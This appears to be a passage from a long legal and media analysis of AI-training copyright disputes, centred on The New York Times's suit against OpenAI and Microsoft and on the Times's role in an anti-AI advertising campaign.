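- She has lost 2,000 sales. If 500 of them are due to something else, such as readers having less money, AI-written books have cost her 1,500.
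- A model trained only on licensed books and on books out of copyright might also have written passable romances. If those would have cost her 1,200 sales, the unlicensed training is responsible for only 300.
- If the developer had left out her novels and kept everyone else's, the model would have been practically the same. The harm from copying her own books is then close to zero.

Developers prefer the last figure. It is hard to defend because the Supreme Court, in a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Without that rule, a million copied authors could each prove that the copying had hurt them all collectively and still lose. The choice between 1,500 and 300 is harder. The third premise requires 300, since the author can complain only about what the unlicensed copying added. To work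 that out, an expert would have to estimate the abilities of a model that nobody has built.

The lower figure could also shrink. If developers can make a model that writes equally good romances using only licensed and public-domain books, unlicensed training will have done almost no extra harm, even if AI has ruined the market for romance novels. An author who loses her living this way will not care much which books the model trained on, but copyright law can help her only if they included hers or books like hers. This seems to be the most serious limit on the theory, which can make developers pay for unlicensed material but cannot protect writers from AI in general.

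The dilution theory would also help some creators more than others. By Chhabria's reasoning, AI-generated books threaten the best-known authors least, because readers want those authors' books in particular. Jonathan Franzen and George Saunders, who both signed the advertisement, would therefore have weaker dilution claims than an unknown writer of detective stories. Chhabria also suggested that a model able to report accurately on current events could do great harm to newspapers, whose stories are rarely by famous authors and lose most of their value within a day or so.

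Music may provide the clearest evidence of lost income. Many streaming services divide a pool of money according to each song's share of all plays. If AI-generated songs get a tenth of the plays and the pool stays the same size, human musicians lose a tenth of it, even if people listen to their songs as often as before. An economist could calculate that loss from a service's own records, without guessing what listeners would otherwise have chosen, but would still have to show how much of it was due to unlicensed training.

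### Music, pictures and video

Courts have so far considered fair use in AI training mainly in cases about text. Developers raise the same defence in the suits over songs, pictures and films, but the facts in several of those suits are worse for them.

In Concord v. Anthropic, the music publishers asked the court to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair later. She did not decide whether the training was fair use. If the publishers can prove that Claude repeated their lyrics to users, they will have the evidence of copied output that the writers suing Meta lacked.

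Suno, the song generator, admitted in August 2024 that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, and said that this was fair use. Suno would find it harder than Meta to show a different purpose, because its users get songs, which the record companies also sell. But it has a defence that makers of text models don't. The Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sound of an old one, as long as they don't reuse the recording itself. Suno can argue that Congress has already decided that record companies must tolerate sound-alikes, so courts should not count even large numbers of them as harm under the fourth factor. The record companies can answer that a human imitator hires musicians and does not begin by copying millions of recordings. Songwriters and their publishers are in a stronger position, because the rule covers only recordings and does not allow anyone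 to copy a tune.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, has sued Stability AI in Britain and California. A British judge mostly ruled against Getty in November 2025. The ruling did not decide whether the training was lawful, though some reports treated it as a victory for AI training. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The judge decided that the finished model was not an "infringing copy" under British law, since it did not store Getty's pictures. She had no reason to consider American fair use, which is at issue in the California suit.

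Disney and Universal's case against Midjourney raises the question of whether a model's outputs are fair use, as well as its training. Midjourney pleaded fair use in August 2025 and pointed out that people at the studios used its product. Even if a court accepts that training an image model is fair use, it could still find that a picture of Darth Vader made for a paying customer is not. Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for developers whose models were not giving users copies of the plaintiffs' books, whereas the studios' complaint contains many Midjourney images of their characters. The studios could win without persuading the court that training is unlawful, in which case Midjourney might only have to block certain pictures.

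Williams wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (5 November 2026) that US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. By then both sides were concentrating on the combined suits against OpenAI in Manhattan. The technology companies' trade association, CCIA, argued in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use and called that litigation the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the matter. The Copyright Alliance told the same court that OpenAI should not rely on the Anthropic and Meta rulings, and that the Supreme Court's Warhol decision had undermined the older cases those rulings relied on. The Ross appeal has since strengthened the Warhol argument, because the three judges compared the purposes of the two products and gave the developer almost no credit for the training in between.

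## The New York Times's case against OpenAI

The Times tried to make a deal with OpenAI before suing it. In its complaint, the newspaper said it had approached OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 to raise its copyright concerns and seek a commercial agreement. OpenAI said in a January 2024 blog post that it had been discussing a "high-value partnership" in which ChatGPT would display Times reporting in real time and credit the paper. It also said it had told the Times that no single source, including the Times, contributed much to training its models. That claim suited OpenAI as a buyer, since it left display as the main thing worth paying for.

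The two companies last communicated on 19 December 2023. The Times sued eight days later, and OpenAI says it learned of the lawsuit by reading the Times.

### The complaint

The Times also sued Microsoft because Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI and ran the computing system on which OpenAI trained its models. The Times accused the two companies of using millions of its articles and causing billions of dollars in damages, but did not name an exact sum (Bergen, 2023). It also wanted OpenAI to destroy AI models and databases that contained its work, according to CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024).

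Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, later divided the accusations into two stages in the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025). In training, the companies allegedly collected Times articles from the web, stored them and ran them through the models. In output, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot allegedly repeated or closely paraphrased those articles in their answers.

The Times could win on either claim and lose on the other. OpenAI's unlicensed training could be infringement even if no user ever saw a sentence from the newspaper, and an answer that reprints most of an article could infringe even if the training is fair use.

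The output claim also covers two mechanisms. A model may have memorised an old article during training. Since 2023, ChatGPT has also been able to look things up on the web, much as Perplexity's product does, including news too recent for the model to have memorised. Lawyers in the case call this second mechanism "grounding".

### The reproduced articles

The Times's complaint includes an exhibit with 100 examples of copied output. For each one, its team gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, the opening of a Times article and let it continue. Language models predict the next words, so this is a natural way to test whether one has memorised the rest. GPT-4 reproduced the text that followed almost word for word, often for several paragraphs. The complaint also includes a chat in which a user tells ChatGPT that a paywall is blocking "Snow Fall", a 2012 feature about an avalanche, and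 asks for the first paragraph. ChatGPT supplied that paragraph and then the next one.

OpenAI called this kind of copying a "rare bug" that it was working to fix (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*). It also accused the Times of manipulating its prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts, and pointed out that the articles were years old and had spread to many other websites. In February 2024 its lawyers told the court that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a web page that the company keeps updating, still describes the results as "forced regurgitation".

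OpenAI's objection is a good answer to the claim of market harm, because a reader who needs the opening of an article to get the rest, and may have to try many times, will probably find it easier to subscribe. The objection is weaker against the charge that the model contains copies. GPT-4 could not have reproduced several paragraphs of a particular article, however it was prompted, unless its weights recorded them. The exhibit is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised some Times articles, though it is poor evidence of how often ordinary users received them.

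### What survived the motion to dismiss

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss some of the claims against them, but not the central claim about training. He ruled on their requests in the Times case and two related ones in late March 2025, and explained his rulings in an opinion on 4 April. The Daily News and seven sister papers had brought one of the related cases, and the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), which publishes the magazine *Mother Jones*, had brought the other.

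| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct infringement in 2019 and 2020, which OpenAI said was too long ago | Survived |
| Contributory infringement, meaning that the companies helped users to infringe | Survived |
| Removing copyright information from articles (OpenAI) | Survived for the Daily News papers and CIR, but not for the Times |
| Removing copyright information from articles (Microsoft) | Dismissed |
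| Distributing copies without that information (both companies) | Dismissed |
| Unfair competition by taking fresh news | Dismissed permanently |
| Weakening the Daily News papers' trademarks | Survived |
| Summarising CIR's articles | Dismissed permanently |

Ruling on CIR's complaint about condensed versions of its articles, Stein held that two texts are not similar in the legal sense if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI now relies on that ruling against all the news publishers.

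Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the publishers, welcomed the chance to show a jury how the two companies were "profiting wildly from stealing the original content of newspapers", according to NPR's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). The newspapers' lawyers were already using the campaign's word, "stealing", although they were suing for infringement. OpenAI welcomed the narrowing of the case.

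The Times case is part of the multidistrict litigation that brought a dozen suits together before Stein in April 2025. The plaintiffs are authors, including the Authors Guild and its members, and news publishers. The publishers are the Times, the Daily News papers, CIR, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. Stein dismissed more claims in the Times and Ziff Davis suits in August 2026, and later that month the Times had a third amended complaint on file.

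### The fight over the chat logs

The publishers needed records of ordinary users' conversations to find out how often those users received copied articles. OpenAI had billions of these records. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), who handles the exchange of evidence, ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The parties ended that continuing duty in October through the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

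They also fought about how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. By OpenAI's account, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. But when Wang ordered it to produce the 20 million, the company objected, arguing that disclosing so much private information was out of proportion to the needs of the case (OpenAI, 2025). The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

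In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. The older logs matter because how much protected text appears in later ones depends on the filter as well as on how much the model has memorised.

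On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2026) wrote that OpenAI had claimed for two years that it could not efficiently search its training data or its logs. The court had therefore made the publishers do the searching themselves, in a locked-down room in San Francisco. They said an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, admitted in April 2026 that the company could run such searches and had already done so. They also accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of replacing millions of the logs that the publishers had chosen for the sample. Much of Monaco's testimony is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the accusation.

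The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs. They also want him to find that the full records contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, and to tell the jury so. Lieberman told the Associated Press that the motion was about how ChatGPT "was trained on stolen journalism" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

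OpenAI has in turn accused the Times of deleting evidence of how its staff used OpenAI's models. It also says the data loss behind an earlier complaint resulted from a settings change the newspaper had requested.

### 10.8 million articles

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* compares the three motions. The authors, who are the class plaintiffs, filed their own motion with a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

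The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 Times articles published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI argues that the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of these works in its training data, which would leave about 4.5 million with no evidence of copying.

The Times and the Daily News papers ask Stein for judgment only on articles that meet two tests. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. A 500-word article contains 498 overlapping three-word sequences, so at least 399 would have to match. Articles that fail either test would go to a jury.

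OpenAI obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text to researchers. The collection contains nearly everything the paper published between January 1987 and June 2007, and its licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development. This makes the collection a particularly awkward source for OpenAI, which can still argue that training on it was fair use but can't easily claim that it was unaware of the terms.

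The publishers also want Stein to rule that statutory damages run per article, not per issue of the newspaper. The Copyright Act treats a compilation as one work when a court sets these damages, and a newspaper is arguably a compilation. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages would be about $4.5 billion for six million Times articles, but about $26 million for the roughly 35,000 daily issues the Times printed between 1928 and 2024. Both figures assume that the Times wins on everything it has asserted, but how the court counts works could matter almost as much as fair use.

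### The four factors

#### Purpose

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that journalists write for readers, while OpenAI used the articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. It relies on the Anthropic and Meta rulings, and on the Second Circuit's 2015 decision that Google could scan whole books to make them searchable. Stein has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions because it is the appeals court above his. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft made the same argument about the model behind Copilot.

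The publishers answer that the companies copied journalism to build commercial substitutes for it. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports their argument that the two California rulings are different because the writers who sued had not shown that the models' output competed with their books. In October the publishers filed another brief, which accused the companies of wanting a world where they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

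The result on this factor depends largely on whether Stein compares the finished products, as the Third Circuit did in the Ross appeal. That comparison would help the publishers, but probably less than it helped Thomson Reuters, because Ross's tool did one job, while people use ChatGPT for many tasks unrelated to news.

OpenAI also argues that the Times uses OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer. Wang had earlier refused to make the Times hand over evidence about its use of AI because, as SDNY Blog reported, fair use is about what the defendant did with the copyrighted work. She was probably right, since a newspaper can find a product useful and still object to how a company made it.

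#### Nature and amount

OpenAI argues that news articles are mostly factual and deserve less protection than fiction. Its lawyers picked out some of the least literary works in the case: sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, and Colorado snow totals for one day in October 2023. These examples fairly show how broad the Times's claim is, but they don't represent the newspaper as a whole, which also publishes criticism, opinion and long investigative features.

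OpenAI doesn't deny that training can involve whole articles. It argues that copying them whole was reasonable for the purpose, and that what matters under the Google decision is how much of a work the public gets to see.

Both sides therefore measured how much of an article ChatGPT will reproduce. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the sample of 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such cases. The longest passages OpenAI cites were 29 and 43 words. The expert then asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He also tried to extract the text of 19 articles with over 9,400 prompts and got an average of 2.3% of it.

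By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and versions of the models that the public can't use. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those. OpenAI compares this with the Google case, where the plaintiffs recovered 16% of a book from the search tool and still lost.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT is a free copy of the Times archive. But the percentages make OpenAI's case look somewhat stronger than it is. Most conversations in the sample presumably had nothing to do with news, so copying would be rare among them even if ChatGPT reproduced an article every time someone asked for one. And 2.6% of the Times's six million articles would be over 150,000. If Stein grants the sanctions motion, OpenAI may also lose the right to use the sample of 20 million conversations.

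#### Harm to the market

OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied data on individual internet users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. He had too little individual data for CIR and The Intercept, so he looked at their total traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI adds that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. It also stresses that more than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. Few people will cancel a subscription because ChatGPT can provide information from articles that old.

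The publishers reply that fair use is a defence, so the companies have to prove there was no harm. The publishers are right about the burden of proof, but OpenAI says they offered no traffic study. If so, the companies' burden is easier to meet because there are no contrary figures to rebut. The Times's growth is weaker evidence that ChatGPT did no harm, because the paper might have grown faster without it.

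The publishers' evidence against Microsoft looks stronger. Microsoft's records show that people clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from Copilot than from its ordinary search engine, Bing, although the public version hides the figures. The publishers also cite the head of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. He calculated that Google collected two pages for each visitor it sent to a site in 2015 and 18 in June 2025, while OpenAI collected 1,500. How often AI products send readers to the original sites matters to the comparison with Google's book search, which could lead people to the books.

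The publishers also argue that AI-generated articles dilute the market for their work, drawing on Chhabria's ruling in the Meta case. Using OpenAI's published prices, they calculated that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. They describe a company, Prism News, that runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees.

OpenAI argues that nobody owns facts, so the publishers can't stop ChatGPT from telling people that Gustavo Dudamel is the New York Philharmonic's music director, even if people who learn it there never open the newspaper. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about Google, holding that copyright generally doesn't protect against losing a sale because a snippet supplied a fact. In its companion brief against the authors, OpenAI also argues that neither dilution nor lost licence fees count as legal harm. The argument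 about facts is probably the company's best, because it follows the reasoning of the court that would hear the appeal, but it doesn't cover an answer that borrows an article's wording or structure.

### ChatGPT's web searches

OpenAI defends its web searches separately. When a user asks a question about current events, ChatGPT turns it into a search query and sends it to Bing, which returns links and short extracts. ChatGPT chooses the pages that look useful, requests their contents, and writes an answer with links. OpenAI says that for more than 96% of the alleged copying through search, it received only Bing's extracts and never requested the page.

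OpenAI's main argument is again that it takes facts. It also argues that the publishers gave implied permission. Websites can post a file called robots.txt that tells automated visitors which pages not to visit, and OpenAI announced in March 2023 that its browsing program would follow these files. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper waited nearly a year before blocking the program. OpenAI argues that it could take this silence as consent for any copies made in the meantime.

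This is an opt-out rule, which the Human Artistry Campaign's principles reject. Courts have accepted it for search engines, which send readers to the pages they copy. It seems less natural for a service that many people use instead of visiting the page. A judge in the same Manhattan court refused to infer such permission in a 2013 case about a news-monitoring service. OpenAI says the company in that case had offered no expert evidence about how robots.txt works.

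The publishers are not yet asking for judgment against OpenAI on the grounding or output claims, because they think the court must first decide the sanctions motion. They are asking for judgment on those claims against Microsoft, which wants judgment in its own favour on every claim.

Finally, the publishers claim that OpenAI stripped bylines and copyright notices from articles before training. The law requires the removal to be intentional, and OpenAI replies that any notices were lost by accident when its software extracted only the readable text from web code.

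### The government's statement

The Trump administration sided with OpenAI on 1 September 2026, in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this appears to be the first time the US government has intervened in the AI training cases, and its view is only advisory.

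The department's lawyers argue that courts should judge each use separately and that training is highly transformative, but they take no position on output. Much of their case is about policy. They write that rules that make AI harder to develop would threaten national security, and that licence fees would leave training to the largest technology companies while subsidising "old mainstream media companies". They take no position on whether a licensing system would work.

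The department also argues that AI benefits the public by helping small publishers compete, because a writer with little money can generate a picture for an article instead of hiring a photographer or paying for a licence. The photographers' associations behind "Stealing Isn't Innovation" would see that loss of work and licence fees as the harm they complain of.

The statement gives OpenAI support from a respectable source but adds little evidence. Its point about large companies is serious, though OpenAI is an odd company to benefit from it.

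### A withdrawn study and 56 briefs

In October, Stein struck from the evidence a study the plaintiffs had cited, which suggested that AI-written books were displacing books by people. OpenAI had complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers helped fund the study without disclosing this. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, notes that the study's author denies any conflict of interest, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike it. Losing the study probably hurts the authors more than the newspapers, since it was about books. It matters to them because the authors suing Meta lost for lack of this kind of evidence.

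The court had received 52 amicus briefs by the 30 October deadline. Albanese counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. Stein accepted 56 briefs on 6 November.

Many of the people and groups involved in the case had already taken sides over the advertisements. Hendrix lists the RIAA, SAG-AFTRA, the Association of American Publishers and the News/Media Alliance among the plaintiffs' supporters, and all four belong to the coalition behind the campaign. Public Knowledge, where one of the campaign's two main critics works, supported OpenAI. Cate Blanchett, who signed the advertisement, joined a brief that asked for no particular outcome but argued that licences for AI training are workable.

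OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive submissions on its website and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company left out the brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither side. The foundation told Stein that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Its brief is more useful than most, because Wikipedia's articles are free to reuse and the foundation has no subscriptions to protect.

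Judges may adopt an argument from any brief or ignore them all, so the number of briefs on each side is weak evidence of what the law is.

### What Stein could decide

Stein could rule that training was fair use, that it was not, or that the answer depends on disputed facts that a jury must decide. He could also divide the case, as Alsup did with Anthropic, and treat the licensed research collection, the scraped web pages and ChatGPT's searches differently.

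Even if the publishers win entirely on fair use, the court would still have to decide damages and the claims over articles that fall below the publishers' matching tests. Some of ChatGPT's answers could still infringe if OpenAI wins on training. OpenAI's lawyers accept in a footnote that the court must analyse an answer separately if the publishers claim it is too similar to an article. The authors' complaint that OpenAI took books from pirate sources could also survive if Stein follows Alsup in judging the downloads on their own.

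Axios expected a decision within months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for oral argument, but the court had not announced a hearing date by mid-November. As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's page on the case listed no ruling on fair use.

The losing side will almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit. If Stein decides only part of the case, the loser would normally have to wait until he has decided the rest, unless he allows an earlier appeal. A Second Circuit ruling would bind the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but not those in San Francisco.

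## A newspaper that campaigns, sues and sells licences

When The New York Times ran the advertisements, it was suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity and collecting licence fees from Amazon. Newspapers often print advertisements for causes they have no opinion on, so printing these doesn't by itself show that the Times took a side.

### Selling space, giving it away and joining in

A newspaper can sell space for an advertisement without anyone on its staff agreeing with it. In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King paid the Times about $4,800 for a full-page appeal called "Heed Their Rising Voices", which carried the names of 64 people, many of them famous. An Alabama official sued for libel over errors in the text, which led to New York Times v. Sullivan, one of the Supreme Court's most important rulings on press freedom. The Times employee who approved the page testified that he had trusted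 the reputations of the people named in it.

A newspaper can also give the space away or discount it. In 2007 the campaign group MoveOn.org paid the Times $64,575 for a full-page advertisement attacking General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, when the correct price was $142,083. The Times called the discount a mistake, and MoveOn paid the $77,508 difference. Until then, the newspaper had in effect subsidised the advertisement, whether or not its managers agreed with it.

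The Times openly joined the cause in January 2026. "Today, we are supporting a public awareness campaign", its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, said in a statement quoted by IP CloseUp. He said the aim was to fight "the systematic theft of our work by A.I. companies", where "our" plainly included the Times. Shape Advocacy, the group behind the notice that the Writers Guild of Ireland passed on, had also called the Times a partner, a term organisers don't usually use for a newspaper that has only sold them advertising space.

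The Times may have charged for the space even though it joined the campaign, and nobody has published the price. The sum was probably small for the company, which earned $155.4 million from print advertising in 2025, according to The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2026), or about $426,000 a day. A few free pages would have cost far less than the $13.3 million it spent on its AI lawsuits that year. Its name and front page were probably more valuable contributions.

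### What the Times has at stake

The Times sued Perplexity in December 2025, about seven weeks before the advertisements. It accuses the company of copying its work and of attaching the newspaper's name to statements that Perplexity's software made up.

The Times is a listed company, so it publishes what these lawsuits cost. The New York Times Company (2026) reported the figure for the first quarter of 2026. The next two figures come from Sure Dividend (2026), an investment newsletter, and *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026), on a Japanese site about the media business.

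| Period | Cost of the AI lawsuits |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $10.8 million |
| 2025 | $13.3 million |
| January to March 2026 | $4.2 million |
| April to June 2026 | $4.6 million |
| July to September 2026 | $3.8 million |
| Total | $36.7 million |

These figures are higher than the ones the company's leaders use in public. *New York Times chief* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Sulzberger spoke of more than $20 million on 1 June 2026. Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, put it at $20 million three weeks later. The company's accounts show that the total had already reached $28.3 million at the end of March. The Times can afford it, since the 2025 bill was about 3% of that year's operating profit, but Axios pointed out that few other news companies could.

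The Times signed its first AI licence while it was suing OpenAI. In May 2025, Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* reported that Amazon would get several years' use of the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic. Amazon may train its models on this material and have its voice assistant, Alexa, give summaries of articles, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. A Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year. At that rate, 18 to 22 months of payments would cover everything the Times had spent on the AI suits by September 2026.

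In the first quarter of 2026, the part of The New York Times Company's business that includes licensing brought in $5 million more than a year earlier, mainly because of higher licensing revenue, the company said. A quarter of Amazon's reported annual licensing payment would be $5 million or slightly more, so Amazon alone could explain the increase. Compared with February's version, the company's standard list of business risks in May also had a new phrase about depending on other companies' platforms to "maintain and grow our licensing revenues".

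Kopit Levien told staff that the Amazon deal fitted the principle that "high-quality journalism is worth paying for", according to KTIK. The Times can consistently license articles to a company that asked for them while suing one that took them without asking. In September 2026 she said that an AI company needs the newspaper's permission, must let it control how its work is used, and must pay what the Times considers a fair price (Katz, *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*, 2026). A month later the Times joined SPUR, a coalition of more than 80 publishers and other members that is developing ways to track AI companies' use of articles and make licensing easier, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

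The lawsuits and the licence help each other. The risk of a lawsuit gives other AI companies a reason to buy a licence. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, wrote that newly unsealed material from the OpenAI case could strengthen publishers in licence negotiations. Amazon's payments also show the court that someone will pay to train on Times articles. But OpenAI could use the price in its own defence, because the $4.5 billion that the Times could win at the minimum rate of damages equals 180 years of Amazon's payments at $25 million a year.

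The advertisement recommended licensing as the "better way". The Times sells licences, so the advertisement promoted one of the newspaper's own products as well as arguing for a public policy.

### The speech in Marseille

Sulzberger gave the fullest account of the newspaper's position on 1 June 2026, in a speech to the World News Media Congress, a gathering of publishers from more than 60 countries. In the speech, reproduced in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, he accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property". He said he was not against AI and that Times staff use it.

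His main argument was that AI companies pay for the talent, computing equipment and energy that go into a model, and would never tap a power line illegally, but take the data without asking. The comparison with electricity isn't exact, because a power company can't sell the same unit twice, while the Times can license one article to Amazon and OpenAI and still print it. Software is a closer comparison, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make and technology companies still expect their customers to pay for it.

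Private investment in AI in the United States came to nearly $350 billion in 2025. Sulzberger estimated that less than half of 1% of it, which would be under $1.75 billion, was going to the people and companies that create the data. His estimate is rough because he based it on the licensing deals whose size the press had reported. He also seems to have left out the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers, which alone would be 0.43% of the investment. He had some reason to omit it, since Anthropic was settling a claim about pirated books and spreading the payments over more than a year, but a listener would still have assumed that his estimate included money paid to authors.

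Creators' share is small either way, but that doesn't show it is too small. OpenAI has said that no single source matters much to its models, and if so, any one newspaper will struggle to get a high price for its archive. But the developers could not manage if they lost all their sources at once. This helps explain why Sulzberger urged publishers to work together, and with other creative industries, as the Times had done in January.

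He overstated the legal position when he said that AI companies' choices "violate settled law". Two judges in San Francisco had already found training on books to be fair use, and no appeals court had yet ruled. He had a better case about the answers that AI products give every day than about training. He cited one study in which AI models sent readers to other sites at a rate 96% lower than Google search, and another in which about 30% of visits by AI companies' scraping programs broke a website's explicit restrictions.

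He also said that the Times published nearly half a million works in 2025, from articles to podcasts, "at a cost of over 2 billion dollars". That figure must include a good deal of spending on things other than journalism, because the company's total operating costs that year were $2.39 billion, including $307 million for sales and marketing and $264 million for product development.

Sulzberger was less hopeful about licensing than the coalition, which had promised in its January advertisement that with licences "It is possible to have it all". In Marseille he said there was "good reason to question" whether licence fees or small payments per use would make up for the readers and revenue publishers were losing to AI products. He advised publishers to ask whether an offer was anywhere near fair value, and whether they would keep a real say in how the buyer used their work.

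### The conflict of interest

The New Republic called the speech "unabashedly crusading", a stance it thought Times publishers had rarely if ever taken before. The article supported Sulzberger, but a critic could use the same description as a complaint. The Times is suing AI companies for a great deal of money and helped a campaign tell the public that companies like these are thieves, while many people rely on it for news of the dispute.

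Public sympathy can help a litigant by persuading lawmakers, encouraging other publishers to sue, or making an AI company more willing to buy a licence. But suing doesn't oblige a newspaper to keep quiet, and the AI companies also promote their interests outside court. OpenAI and Google urged the government in 2025 to let their models train on copyrighted work, according to beSpacific, and OpenAI argues its side of the Times case on its website. Sulzberger said that a venture capital firm behind many AI investments had become the country's largest political donor. If AI companies may press their interests like this, so may the Times, but readers expect impartial news about OpenAI from the Times and don't expect it from OpenAI's website.

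It is harder to tell whether readers mistook the advertisement for disinterested speech. They could see that it was an advertisement signed by creators, but its text did not mention that the Times supported the campaign, was suing AI companies and sold licences to another. IP CloseUp, which admired the campaign, told its readers about the Times's lawsuits in one sentence. The Times could have met most of this objection by printing a similar sentence at the foot of the page.

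The Times routinely discloses the conflict in its articles about OpenAI by stating that it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and that they deny the claims. Its reporters work separately from the business staff who sell advertising and negotiate licences. In an interview that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in February, Sulzberger said that he keeps a passage from an ancestor's will taped above his computer, telling the family to protect the newspaper's "editorial independence and integrity". He also argued for enforcing intellectual property rights against AI companies during an appearance at the school, according to Mediaite's *NY Times Publisher*.

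The weak point in this defence is that the newsroom's top editor reports to Sulzberger, the publisher, who also chairs the company that is suing. The separation doesn't cover everyone below him either, since the Times columnist Maureen Dowd signed on to the campaign.

The Times's treatment of the Marseille speech suggests that the newsroom stays separate from the company's campaign. The business side issued the text as a press release, and The New Republic found no mention of it in the news, business or opinion pages. The magazine attributed this to the newsroom's old habit of almost never reporting on itself. That should reassure anyone who fears that Times reporters promote the company's lawsuits, but it also meant that the paper gave its readers no independent account of what its publisher was campaigning for.

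None of this shows whether the Times covers AI fairly. To check, someone could compare its articles with those of newspapers that have no lawsuit or licence at stake, but such newspapers are becoming rarer. USA Today, for example, sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times.

### The judge and a possible jury

The advertisements are unlikely to affect Judge Stein's decision on fair use. He has to decide the written motions before him on the law and the evidence that the two sides have filed. As a federal judge, he also has the job for life, so he doesn't need newspaper readers' approval. If the campaign was meant to win over the Trump administration, it failed, because the Justice Department backed OpenAI seven months later.

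The case probably gives the publishers better publicity than a paid advertisement, because journalists treat court filings as news. One filing in September led to a newsletter from The Information, *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers*. Publishers' allies also wrote about the motions. Kint runs Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers. Four days after the two sides filed, Kint (2026) concluded from the motions, in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, that "The ends can’t justify the means".

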